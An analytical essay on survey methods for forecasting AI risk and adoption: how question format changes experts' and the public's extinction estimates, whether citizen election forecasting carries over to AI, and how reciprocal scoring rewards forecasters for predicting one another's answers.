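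The same people were surveyed twice, so the drop can't come from a difference between two samples. But the institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the results don't show which mattered more. Randomly assigning respondents to four groups would separate the two effects. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in the form "1 in X". In each pair, one group would see examples of rare events and the other would see only common ones, such as rolling a five with a die.

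That experiment would show what changes the answers, but not which answers are most accurate. To test accuracy, Karger suggests asking questions with known answers, such as the chance that someone dies from lightning or under a falling fridge. The format that gives the most accurate answers to those questions would be the strongest candidate for asking about extinction. In early results from a few hundred people, the institute found that some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of rare events.

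The median estimate for AI changed little relative to the median for all causes, from two-fifths of it in the first survey to half in the second. People's sense of how AI compares with other dangers seems to have been much steadier than their numerical estimates.

### Would a tiny belief come out as 5%?

If college graduates can give 2% and later 1 in 30 million, AI researchers might also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. Katja Grace responds in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally choose 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%.

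Evidence from other surveys partly supports this. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that people who type in a probability answer 0%, 50% or 100% more often than people who mark a point on a line. ESPAI respondents typed their answers, so zero was an easy choice for anyone who thought the risk negligible. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT answers, found that seven people gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. Others in the tournament gave one in a million or less.

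The public survey's median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, but this doesn't refute Grace's claim. A median can fall that far even if few people did what Grace finds implausible, which is to write 5% when they believe the risk is tiny. Suppose that 49 people out of 100 first write 0% or 1%, two write 5% and 49 write more than 5%. If the first 51 people all switch to 1 in 15 million and the rest don't change their answers, the median falls from 5% to 1 in 15 million, although only two people wrote 5% for a risk they believed was tiny. To test Grace's claim, one would have to look at what the people who began with 5% or more wrote the second time.

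Grace also points to the rest of the distribution. If 5% means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% or 50% means, and it would be strange if many researchers truly believed the risk was above 10% but almost none believed it was near 5%. This argument supports the mean better than the median. Suppose that everyone who answered below 10% on the general question really meant zero. The median would then be zero, but the mean would fall from 16.2% to no lower than 10%, because these people were at most 59% of the group and contributed less than six points to it. To dismiss the mean, a critic has to argue that people who wrote 20% or 50% were confused too. Khan's 15% makes that conceivable, though a remark in an interview is weak evidence about researchers who work with probabilities.

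Grace's last argument is that people who have thought more about the subject do not give lower estimates. Across the three extinction questions, respondents who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had given it little or very little. Grace argues that if seeing examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought about the subject most should have come across some and given lower estimates.

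The 5% among people who had barely considered the subject shows that committed worriers did not produce the headline median. The 9% is harder to interpret because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, worry may lead people to think about AI, rather than the other way round. Someone can also read about AI for years without comparing its risks with lightning strikes. The paper also reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. That can't be right, because the paper gives both groups a median of 5% on the same question, and if 71% of a group's answers exceed 10%, its median must too.

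So Grace has good reasons to doubt that most researchers who wrote 5% meant one in a million, but has no direct test of this. As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried its examples on experts or superforecasters. AI Impacts could show them to a random half of the respondents in a future ESPAI.

### Do the questions spread alarm?

In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who had declined to take part in its survey to say why. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI and attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Another objection is that unworried researchers quit the survey in disapproval when they see questions about extinction, so the results come from the worried ones.

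The second charge is easy to check. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end of the survey, and hardly anyone skipped the questions on extinction. Grace works out the worst case, in which the 5% who left and the 5% of the remainder who skipped the last extinction question were the least worried people in the sample. The true medians would then be the figures now at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles, and both are still 5%.

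As for the content, Grace replies that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers, including misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rulers, before the survey mentioned extinction at all. In that part of the survey, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace also defends publishing the results, because even rough guesses can show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People have often assumed that none do, which would be a good reason for the public to relax.

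This defence leaves open whether mentioning extinction makes people rate it as more likely. All respondents see "e.g. human extinction" in the long-run question before they reach one of the three extinction questions. AI Impacts could look for such an effect in its existing data by checking whether people who had just rated misinformation and inequality answered the long-run question differently from those who had not.

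### Conditions, definitions and people

In May and June 2026, LEAP's ninth wave collected forecasts of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

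| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2% and 10% estimates are compatible because they assume different rates of progress. An expert who gave both, and who thought slow and rapid progress were equally likely and the only possibilities, would put the overall risk at 6%. A newspaper that quoted either number without its condition would misstate that expert's overall estimate by four percentage points. The 0.08% figure also shows that these experts are willing to use fractions of a percent.

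Experts' written reasons explain part of the fivefold gap. Both optimists and pessimists thought fast progress would leave society less time to adapt, although some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Shares like these may be more trustworthy than the probabilities, because a respondent whose figures for AI and for all causes are both ten times too high still gives the right share.

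Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, also gave higher estimates when asked to assume that AGI exists by 2070. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), a blog post about the XPT, reports that their median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1% under that assumption. The organisers asked the follow-up question months after the tournament, so the estimates may have changed partly because forecasters had reconsidered.

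Definitions can make just as much difference. The XPT used the same threshold for a catastrophe as LEAP, but counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people remained. Its experts gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. ESPAI's "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" would include a future in which everyone survives but machines permanently hold all the power, which LEAP would not count. LEAP would count an AI-designed plague that killed a billion people before humanity recovered, but ESPAI would not. Grace suspects that many ESPAI respondents had something other than literal extinction in mind, since some of their written comments mention other disasters.

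A project with 22 forecasters, which Karger describes to Rodriguez and Harris, shows how much the definition and deadline can change the same people's forecasts. Those sceptical of the danger gave a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. But they gave a 30% chance, over the next 1,000 years, to a broader set of outcomes that included AI killing half of humanity and leaving people much worse off. The group worried about AI gave 25% and 40%. Much of the disagreement between the two groups was about how soon AI would be dangerous, rather than whether it would be, but a reader who saw only the forecasts for 2100 would miss this.

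In the February 2026 poll for the Summit on Existential Security, the 59 safety leaders gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". ESPAI's 100-year question had similar wording but a median of 5%. The summit poll's earlier deadline should, if anything, have lowered its answers.

The difference in respondents probably explains most of this gap. People who think the risk is negligible seldom work on reducing it or get invited to a summit about it. Only about one in ten ESPAI respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 25% or more, and 25% was the median leader's estimate. The surveys were also more than two years of AI progress apart, and nobody asked ESPAI's respondents the summit's question in 2026. The leaders didn't all have the same event in mind, either. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance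 of permanent disempowerment, and another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

Of the comparisons below, only the two between versions of ESPAI's extinction question used random assignment, so only those two isolate the effect of changing the question. Figures are medians unless marked otherwise.

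| Comparison | Answers | What changed | Respondents randomised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023: general or loss-of-control question | 5% or 10% | Named cause | Yes |
| ESPAI 2023: general or 100-year question | 5% or 5% (means 16.2% or 14.4%) | Deadline | Yes |
| ESPAI 2023: long-run or general question | Means 9% or 16.2% | Definition, condition and number of boxes | No, people answering the general question had answered both |
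| ESPAI 2023: little thought or a lot | 5% or 9% | People | No, they described themselves |
| Public survey, AI extinction: percentage or 1 in X | 2% or 1 in 30 million | Format and examples | No, the same sample answered again |
| XPT superforecasters, AI extinction: no condition or AGI by 2070 | 0.38% or 1% | Condition | No, a later survey of the same group |
| XPT experts, any cause: extinction or catastrophe | 6% or 20% | Definition | No, the same group answered both |
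| Sceptics of AI risk: by 2100 or over 1,000 years | 0.1% or 30% | Definition and deadline | No, the same group answered both |
| LEAP experts, AI catastrophe by 2100: slow or rapid progress | 2% or 10% | Condition | No, one panel forecast both |
| ESPAI 2023 100-year question or 2026 safety leaders | 5% or 25% | People, date, deadline and some wording | No, separate surveys |

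## Asking voters who will win instead of how they will vote

The ESPAI and XPT results show that changing a question changes the answers, but not which version gives better forecasts, because nobody knows yet when HLMI will arrive or what it will do. Elections are easier to learn from because their outcomes become known. For decades pollsters have asked the same voters both how they will vote and who they think will win, so researchers can compare both sets of answers with the result. Political scientists call election predictions based on voters' expectations "citizen forecasting".

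### State races in the United States

*Forecasting Elections* relies mainly on the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. About a month before ten presidential elections between 1952 and 2008, interviewers asked people how they would vote and which candidate would carry their state. This gave Rothschild and Wolfers answers from 13,208 people in 345 races, each race being one state in one election year. They took the candidate named most often as the forecast and scored ties as half right.

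The expectation question gave the right winner in 279 races (81%) and the preference question in 239 (69%). Usually both were right or both were wrong. In the 77 races where only one was right, it was the expectation question 60 times. (Elsewhere the paper counts 76 such races and reports that the expectation question was right in 76% of them.) Voting intentions also added little information beyond expectations. When Rothschild and Wolfers took a weighted average of the two forecasts of each candidate's vote share, the most accurate average put over 90% of the weight on expectations.

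These polls averaged only 38 respondents per state, so chance could easily put the wrong candidate ahead. Rothschild and Wolfers therefore also collected polls from several countries, mostly with about 1,000 respondents. The table shows how often each question gave the right winner. The last two columns leave out Australia because it supplied many polls from very few elections.

| Time before the election | Polls | Who will win | Own vote | Who will win, without Australia | Own vote, without Australia |
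|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | 338 | 83% | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| 91 to 180 days | 91 | 74% | 56% | 76% | 63% |
| Over 180 days | 205 | 48% | 63% | 65% | 61% |

In polls taken more than 180 days before an election, expectations do much worse than intentions, a result Rothschild and Wolfers could not fully explain. But two Australian elections account for 86 of these 205 polls, and without them expectations do slightly better than intentions. Polls about the same election tend to be wrong together, so the 205 polls, which cover only 26 elections, are much weaker evidence than 205 independent polls would be. Excluding Australia also shrinks the lead for expectations in the last 90 days, from eight percentage points to three. Forecasts about AI cover much longer periods than any of these polls.

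### What voters know about other voters

Rothschild and Wolfers explain the advantage by treating each respondent as someone who has taken a small private poll. Suppose a candidate's true support is v, and a respondent knows how m people will vote, including themselves. If those people are a random sample, the candidate's share among them is v on average, with a variance of about 1/(4m) in a close race. The respondent expects the candidate to win if that share is above one half, which has a probability of about

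Φ(2√m × (v − 0.5))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger m is, the more closely people's expectations follow the real margin. Rothschild and Wolfers measured how closely expectations followed the margin and solved for m, which came to about 11. The average respondent did as well as someone who knew how they and ten randomly chosen voters intended to vote.

People's friends are not a random sample of voters. In a survey after the 2000 election, people named up to four others they discussed politics with and said how each had voted. Differences between circles of friends accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in votes. Rothschild and Wolfers conclude that respondents may have drawn on about 20 like-minded acquaintances, who together provide as much information as 11 randomly chosen ones.

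This correction may be too small. Under the usual formula for clustered samples, m people whose votes have a correlation of ρ give as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent voters. If ρ is 0.45, that never exceeds about 2.2, no matter how many friends someone has. To forecast as well as they did, respondents must have known which way their friends usually lean and allowed for it, or had other sources of information. Rothschild and Wolfers consider both possibilities, and present the 11 as a measure of how much people know rather than a literal count of friends.

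There is some separate evidence that friends matter. In *Social Networks and Citizen Election Forecasting* (2018), Leiter, Murr and colleagues found that adding a simple measure of the size of people's social networks improved predictions.

### How the gain grows and shrinks

Suppose 52% of a large electorate supports candidate A. If a pollster asks 100 randomly chosen voters how they will vote, A leads in about 66% of such polls, counting each tie as half a lead.

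Now suppose that each of the 100 knows how ten other randomly chosen people will vote, and names the candidate with a majority among the eleven. Each answer is right 55.4% of the time, compared with 52% for a single vote. Over 100 answers, this small improvement raises the poll's chance of being right to about 86%. A poll asking people how they will vote would need about 740 respondents to do as well. If respondents reported how many of the eleven support each candidate, instead of naming one candidate, the pollster would in effect have 1,100 votes and be right about 91% of the time.

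Overlapping circles remove most of this gain. If the 100 respondents belong to 20 separate circles of eleven people, with five respondents in each, the five in each circle have counted the same eleven votes and give the same answer. The pollster then has only 20 independent answers, and the chance of being right falls to 68%. With ten circles and ten respondents in each, it falls to 63%, and the pollster would do better to ask people how they will vote.

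A shared source can do as much harm. Suppose every respondent again has ten separate acquaintances, but all the respondents have read the same published poll of 100 other voters, which is right 66% of the time. Each respondent adds one vote for that poll's leader to their count and guesses if the total is tied. When the published poll is right, the majority of respondents is almost certain to be right. When it is wrong, each respondent is right only 44% of the time, and the majority only about 10% of the time. Overall, the pollster is right 69% of the time.

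| What the 100 respondents report | Chance of showing the right leader |
|---|---|
| Their own vote | 66% |
| The majority among eleven people, all circles separate | 86% |
| The number supporting each candidate among eleven people, all circles separate | 91% |
| The majority among eleven people, 20 circles | 68% |
| The majority among eleven people, ten circles | 63% |
| The majority among eleven people and one published poll | 69% |

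Asking more people doesn't fix an error they share. If 1,000 respondents had read the published poll, the majority's forecast would nearly always match it and would therefore be correct about 66% of the time, while their own votes would show the correct leader 90% of the time.

Rothschild and Wolfers looked for shared information by measuring how much respondents disagreed. If everyone in a state relied on the same newspaper, they would all expect the same candidate to win. Respondents disagreed a great deal, and only about 14% of the variation in their expectations came from anything common to a whole race. But the data stop in 2008, and voters have since had many more published polls and forecasts to read.

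### British polls since 1950

Britain is a harder test because it has several sizeable parties and the winner is the one with the most seats. Forecasters usually estimate each party's share of the vote and then convert it into seats, and they can make mistakes at either step. In *Vote Expectations versus Vote Intentions*, Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck collected both kinds of poll for 449 months between 1950 and 2017 and compared eight forecasting models.

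One model uses expectations and seven use intentions. Five of the seven assume a uniform national swing, where a party's vote changes by the same amount in every constituency. Another uses the "cube rule", an old formula that turns a modest lead in votes into a much larger lead in seats. The last is the expectations model with intentions substituted, so comparing these two isolates the effect of the question. For each election from 1987 to 2017, the researchers fitted the models to earlier elections and then forecast the result, which gave them 230 months of forecasts. Only three models could cover all eight elections, because the uniform-swing models don't work when constituency boundaries change.

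| Model | Right winner | Average error in seat share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | 80% | 3.9 points |
| Same model with intentions | 73% | 4.9 points |
| Cube rule with intentions | 50% | 5.3 points |

All eight models could forecast the five elections with unchanged boundaries, which cover 137 of the months. The expectations model was right in every one of those months, and the others were right in between 41% and 85% of them. However, this comparison leaves out 1997, when the expectations model did worst. In the years before Labour's landslide, it gave the right winner in only 15% of months, compared with 62% for the same model with intentions.

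The expectations model's overall lead in picking winners depends on one election, the Conservative victory of 2015. In the months before it, the expectations model was right in all 46 and the intentions model in 37% of them. Without 2015, the expectations model would have been right about 74% of the time and the intentions model about 82%. The expectations model's advantage in forecasting seats depends less on that election, since without it the average errors would be about 3.6 points for expectations and 4.0 for intentions.

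### Markets, experts and statistical models

*Accuracy of Vote Expectation Surveys in Forecasting Elections* (Graefe, 2014) found that most respondents expected the eventual winner in 193 of 217 US surveys from 1932 to 2012, or 89%. It also compared voters' expectations with polls of voting intentions, prediction markets, expert judgment and quantitative models over the last 100 days before each of the seven presidential elections from 1988 to 2012. On average, expectations gave the most accurate forecasts of vote shares. *US 2024 -> Expectations*, a page from the election forecasting project PollyVote, which combines forecasts, reports that expectations reduced error by 51% compared with polls and 6% compared with markets. The small difference from markets is unsurprising, because traders are also betting on who will win.

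In a summary of this research, Graefe gives the example of the 2012 US presidential election, which Barack Obama won by about four points. In the last 100 days before the election, polls of how people intended to vote ranged from a three-point lead for Mitt Romney to an 18-point lead for Obama. Forecasts based on who voters expected to win consistently put Obama ahead by between one and six points.

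Part of that stability comes from the way Graefe converts expectations into votes. With the 2016 and 2020 elections added, the formula is

V = 41.4 + 15.9 × E

where V is the percentage of the two-party vote that goes to the party in the White House, and E is the fraction of respondents who expect it to win. Even if E went from 0 to 1, the forecast would only move from about 41% to 57%. The formula builds in the knowledge that presidential elections are usually fairly close, which a raw poll of intentions lacks. Rothschild and Wolfers made similar adjustments to both kinds of answer in their small state polls. The average error in vote share fell from 11.5 to 5.6 points for intentions and from 6.7 to 4.2 for expectations. Expectations were still better, but by much less.

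Graefe, in *Accuracy gains of adding vote expectation surveys to a combined forecast*, reports that an average of polls, markets, experts and models would have been more accurate than expectation surveys in the US elections from 1992 to 2012.

### Asking about friends and family

People asked who will win have to judge the whole country, most of which they know only from the news. A social-circle question instead asks about people they know. In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) told respondents to think of the adults they had been in contact with during the past month. Respondents estimated what percentage of these people would vote and what percentage of those voters would choose each candidate.

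The researchers put these questions into two national polls before the 2016 US election, one run by GfK and one by the University of Southern California (USC). In the USC poll, respondents' answers about their social circles predicted the right winner in 77% of states, compared with 61% for their own voting intentions. In the GfK poll, the figures were 67% and 65%. The social-circle answers had a larger lead in the 11 swing states in GfK's poll, where they were right in 82% and own intentions in 46%. In USC's poll, the swing-state figures were 73% and 64%. An average of thousands of ordinary state polls was right in 90% of all states but only 55% of the swing states. Only the USC social-circle answers predicted an Electoral College majority for Donald Trump, but they were less accurate than own intentions on the national gap between Trump and Hillary Clinton.

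USC also asked its respondents for each candidate's chance of winning, and on average they gave Clinton 53.4% and Trump 42.5%. They had useful information about their own friends, but they favored the candidate who lost the election. Galesic and colleagues suggest that media forecasts of a large Clinton win had influenced these estimates.

Galesic's later surveys mostly found the same. *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025), from the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, reports that the social-circle question has now predicted results better than asking people about their own intentions in eight elections, including the 2024 elections in the US and Austria. In Austria its average error was 1.9 points, compared with 3 for own intentions, although the team ran the survey too late to publish a forecast. In both 2024 surveys, respondents' estimates of how the whole population would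 vote were slightly more accurate than their answers about their social circles, which had not happened in earlier US elections.

Galesic thinks the question works partly because it covers people who refuse to take surveys, and because respondents find it easier to say that a friend supports an unpopular candidate than to admit that they do. The question may also pick up social influence. In the USC poll, changes in how people described their social circles came before changes in their own voting intentions.

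More accurate forecasts of vote shares do not guarantee a correct forecast of the winner. After the 2020 election, Galesic reported that questions about social circles and expected state winners had largely outperformed questions about respondents' own voting intentions. But the answers to those questions had also pointed to a narrow Trump victory in the Electoral College, which Joe Biden won. The poll had too few respondents in each state for good state forecasts.

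### When voters expected the wrong winner

Citizen forecasting failed twice in 2016. Before the British referendum in June, more people expected the country to stay in the European Union than to leave, but 52% voted to leave. Before the US election in November, Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck, in *Using citizen forecasts we predict that with 362 electoral votes, Hillary Clinton*, forecast a comfortable victory for Clinton, but she lost.

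Asking voters who will win also failed in the US in 2024. *Citizen Forecasting for the 2024 Presidential Race* (Leiter and Lewis-Beck, 2024) found in April that 50% expected Trump to win and 38% expected Biden to. *A series of polls asked voters not who they will vote for* (Jackson, 2024) describes Leiter and Lewis-Beck's later polls. In July, around the time Biden withdrew, 54% expected Trump to win and 32% expected Biden to. A month later 56% expected Kamala Harris to win, and in the final poll, which ended on 2 October, 55% expected Harris to win and 42% expected Trump to. On a separate question, most respondents also expected Harris to win the Electoral College. Trump won both the Electoral College and the popular vote.

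A historical record had made the forecasters confident. According to Jackson, they wrote in their summary that since 1956, every candidate whom more than 50% of respondents expected to win had won. That record depends on how one counts people who name nobody or a minor candidate. Rothschild and Wolfers leave them out, and in their data a majority expected the loser to win in 1960, 1980 and 2000.

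Read more carefully, the same answers pointed to a very close race in 2024. PollyVote's formula gives the party in the White House half the vote only if about 54% of respondents expect it to win. Leaving out other answers, 56.7% of the final poll's respondents expected Harris to win, which converts to 50.4% of the two-party vote. Harris received about 49.2%, so the forecast was off by little more than a point but picked the wrong winner. In Civiqs' *Most Voters Expect a Close Presidential Election, Decided Quickly* (2024), more respondents expected Harris to win (45%) than Trump (42%), but the formula converts those answers to 49.6% for Harris, a narrow defeat.

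*New Report* (2025), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), calls ordinary polls of the 2024 election largely accurate because they had shown a close race nationally and in the swing states. In *The 2024 US Presidential Election Forecasts*, Mongrain and Stegmaier find that forecasts using state-level data did well, but that methods relying on survey questions about a rematch between Biden and Trump did not. The rematch never took place, so the failure of those methods doesn't show that voters judged it badly.

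These failures matter more than their number suggests, because most of the method's successes came in hindsight. Murr and Lewis-Beck (2020) note in *Citizen Forecasting 2020* that most studies had used old survey answers to "forecast" past elections, and they knew of only two papers that had appeared before a national election. Researchers working in hindsight can choose which elections to study and how to turn the answers into a forecast, even though they can't change what voters said.

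### What would have to hold for AI

Most of this evidence compares how people intend to vote with who they think will win. "Who will win?" is a question about the respondent's own forecast, like ESPAI's questions about HLMI. The results are a good reason not to base AI forecasts on what experts want, but they don't show that experts should predict their colleagues' opinions instead of giving their own.

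That step assumes that a researcher's opinion about AI is like a vote, and that knowing colleagues' opinions is like knowing how friends will vote. Galesic's surveys come closest to testing this, because the same respondents gave their own forecasts and answered questions about other people. In 2016, respondents' reports of how their social circles would vote predicted the election better than their own forecasts did. But the people they reported on were also the voters who decided the election.

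The advantage carries over only if respondents have local information that the organiser can't get by asking only for respondents' own views. Their errors must also be largely independent, or they will add up, as they do when everyone reads the same misleading poll. And the people they observe must be the ones who produce the outcome.

Forecasts of HLMI meet these conditions only in part. Researchers at different companies have different private information, such as unpublished results or failed training runs. But they also read the same papers, follow the same benchmarks and may have seen the last ESPAI date, so they probably share many errors. And colleagues' opinions, unlike votes, do not decide the outcome. Asking about colleagues would mainly give a more precise estimate of average opinion. That would add little, because with 1,714 answers about HLMI in 2023, ESPAI's sampling error was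 already small compared with the 17-year gap between its two question formats.

Questions about colleagues could still provide information about the 85% of invited researchers who did not respond. If industry researchers seldom answer surveys, academics who work with them could report what they think. Surveys could also ask respondents directly for their local information. Someone at an AI company may know little about when machines will do every task but a lot about what the company's next model can do. An organiser could collect such forecasts from many companies and check them within months.

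The method suits extinction risk less well, because researchers can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe by observing their colleagues, as voters can estimate an election result from their friends' plans. Respondents might be more willing to report a colleague's very high or very low estimate than to admit to one of their own, but that would only improve the measurement of opinion. Some respondents do know relevant facts, such as whether their team skips safety tests to meet a deadline. A survey could ask about these directly, and the answers would be useful even though nobody could convert them into a probability of extinction.

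Adoption is much closer to an election, because the share of workers who use AI is the sum of many separate decisions. Employees can see what their colleagues do, and an accountant and a nurse see different people. Rothschild and Wolfers suggest using expectations to forecast demand for products, which is a similar problem. Maryland Today's *‘Social Sensing’ Could Better Predict Elections, Other Trends, Researchers Find* also describes a proposal to predict trends outside politics by asking people about their friends.

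A survey that asks people about their colleagues should question ordinary workers and managers, because AI researchers mostly know other heavy users. People in the same workplace know many of the same colleagues, so it is probably better to question one person in each of 100 workplaces than ten people in each of ten. An organiser could ask a random half of the sample whether they will be using AI for a particular task in a year, and ask the other half what share of their colleagues will be. Records of use a year later would show which half gave the better forecast. Asking about colleagues would help less if people hide their use of AI from each other, or if everyone bases their answer on the same news stories about a boom.

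How well citizen forecasting works for AI regulation depends on who decides. If a state puts an AI law to a popular vote, the method applies almost unchanged. An ordinary law depends on a few hundred legislators and often on a president's or governor's signature. Most voters know none of these people, so they would mainly repeat what they had read. Legislative staff and lobbyists know much more, but many of them talk to the same people, so 100 of them might provide only a handful of independent answers. They would be most useful if each reported on different legislators, which would let the organiser add up the expected votes.

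## Scoring experts on how well they predict each other

Experts' opinions, unlike votes, don't decide the outcome, but Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and their co-authors see another reason to ask experts to predict one another's forecasts, which is that those predictions can be scored quickly. The tournaments in which Tetlock, a psychologist, first identified superforecasters could reward accuracy because their questions resolved within months. A forecast for 2100 can't be checked that soon, but an organiser can learn within days what another group of skilled forecasters thinks about 2100, and can pay people for predicting it accurately.

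Karger and colleagues call this reciprocal scoring, and argue that it makes people answer for their claims in debates where nobody has had to before. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock add that forecasters need quick feedback to learn, and that scoring them against other people's answers can provide it even for forecasts 25 years ahead.

### How reciprocal scoring works

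The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, randomly divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and gives both groups the same questions. Each person predicts the median of the other group's answers, and the organiser pays them more the closer their prediction is to that median.

Suppose experts are asked how likely AI is to cause a major disaster by 2100. The five members of group B answer 5%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 40%, so their median is 10%. One member of group A answers 12%, a squared error of (0.12 − 0.10)² = 0.0004, and another answers 40%, a squared error of 0.09. If the organiser pays each person $100 minus $1,000 times their squared error, the first earns $99.60 and the second earns $10. The organiser pays group B's members by the same formula, using group A's median.

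The payment doesn't depend on whether the disaster happens. If M is the other group's median and f is a person's answer, that person's expected squared error is

(f − E[M])² + Var(M)

Here E[M] is the median they expect, and Var(M) is their uncertainty about it, which their answer can't change. So they do best by reporting E[M]. This matches their own estimate of the risk only if they expect the other group's median to equal that estimate on average.

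Forecasters should sometimes expect another group's answer to match their own. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) explains the idea with a Schelling point, an answer that people who can't communicate choose because each expects the others to choose it. If everybody expects everybody else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is a natural choice. If a forecaster has studied a question carefully and thinks the other group is just as capable and has seen the same evidence, their best guess at the group's answer is their own estimate.

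### Why honesty can be an equilibrium

A set of answers is an equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. It is an equilibrium for all three to give the same answer, whichever of these numbers it is. If the other two answer 0, someone who spent a week modelling wins nothing by answering 500 million.

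To rule out the lazy equilibria, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always works hard and that the others know somebody like her is taking part. They also assume that everyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by working hard too. One Anna is enough because the prize requires all the answers to match. In a group of twelve scored on medians, one hard worker hardly changes the median, so people have reason to work hard only if they believe that most of the other group is doing so.

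Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. Each forecaster chooses how much effort e to spend and receives a piece of evidence, θᵢ, about the true value θ. The evidence is right on average and has a variance of 1/e, so more effort makes it more precise. The forecaster then submits an answer f and receives a benefit of

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

The first term is the forecaster's own wish to be right, with strength α. The second is the prize, with strength π, for being close to the average answer f̄ (the experiments use the median). C(e) is the cost of the effort. The best answer is a weighted average of what the forecaster expects the truth to be and what they expect others to say:

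f = (α × E[θ] + π × E[f̄]) / (α + π)

If all the others report their own evidence, their errors cancel out and their average, f̄, equals the truth, θ. The forecaster's own evidence, θᵢ, is then the best estimate of both, so reporting it is the best reply and honesty is an equilibrium. A larger prize also makes effort more worthwhile, because better evidence brings the forecaster closer to both the average and the truth.

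The result holds only if α is above zero. If forecasters cared only about the prize, they could all add ten percentage points to their estimates and nobody would gain by stopping. If they care even slightly about being right, each prefers to add a little less than the others do, so the shared exaggeration disappears. The model also assumes that everyone's evidence is independent and unbiased, and that forecasters have no common starting estimate.

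### Proxy scoring

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes a related method, proposed by Witkowski and colleagues in 2017, that doesn't require asking forecasters about other people. Forecasters give ordinary probabilities, and the organiser scores each one by its squared distance from the group's consensus. This is the Brier formula with the consensus as a proxy for the outcome. Someone who says 40% when the consensus is 25% receives a penalty of 0.15², or 0.0225.

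In reciprocal scoring, people answer an expected-consensus question about a separate group chosen for its skill. In proxy scoring, they answer an own-forecast question, and only the organiser compares their answers with the consensus. The organiser can therefore apply proxy scores to old surveys such as ESPAI, whose respondents never predicted anyone else's answers. But if forecasters know about the scores and want to do well, they again have a reason to report the consensus they expect, which is honest only if they believe the consensus will be right on average.

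Proxy scores can also help identify good forecasters before any outcomes are known. Atanasov and Himmelstein sort measures of forecasting skill into five categories, ranked roughly by how closely they track accuracy. Measures based on consensus come second, behind those based on real outcomes and ahead of those based on people's behaviour on the forecasting site, psychological tests and professional expertise. Much of this evidence comes from tournaments with questions that resolved within a year, so it doesn't show that agreeing with the consensus is a sign of skill at forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

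### Matching a panel of superforecasters

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could soon check. In early June 2021, 1,479 people recruited through Prolific forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each, they gave a best estimate (the 50th percentile) and four other percentiles to show their uncertainty. The researchers removed people who had rushed, failed checks or given impossible answers, which left 1,284 participants.

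Each participant was randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes for accuracy against the real outcomes. Another competed for the same prizes by matching a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the five winners were drawn by lot. A separate panel of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

The table gives the median error in each group, in standard deviations from the control group's mean. Lower numbers are better. The control group's medians are below zero because a minority of very poor forecasters raised its mean error.

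| Group | People | Error in best estimate | Error across all five percentiles | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored on real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored on matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Both scored groups clearly beat the control group. Their best estimates were about equally accurate, and the small difference could easily be chance (p = 0.40). Across all five percentiles, the group scored on real outcomes did somewhat better (p = 0.03).

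So people worked about as hard to match a respected panel as they did to match reality. But this was an easy case for the method. Participants read in the instructions that superforecasters are known to be very accurate, and that the best strategy was therefore to be as accurate as possible. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so they had no reason to guess what anyone else would say.

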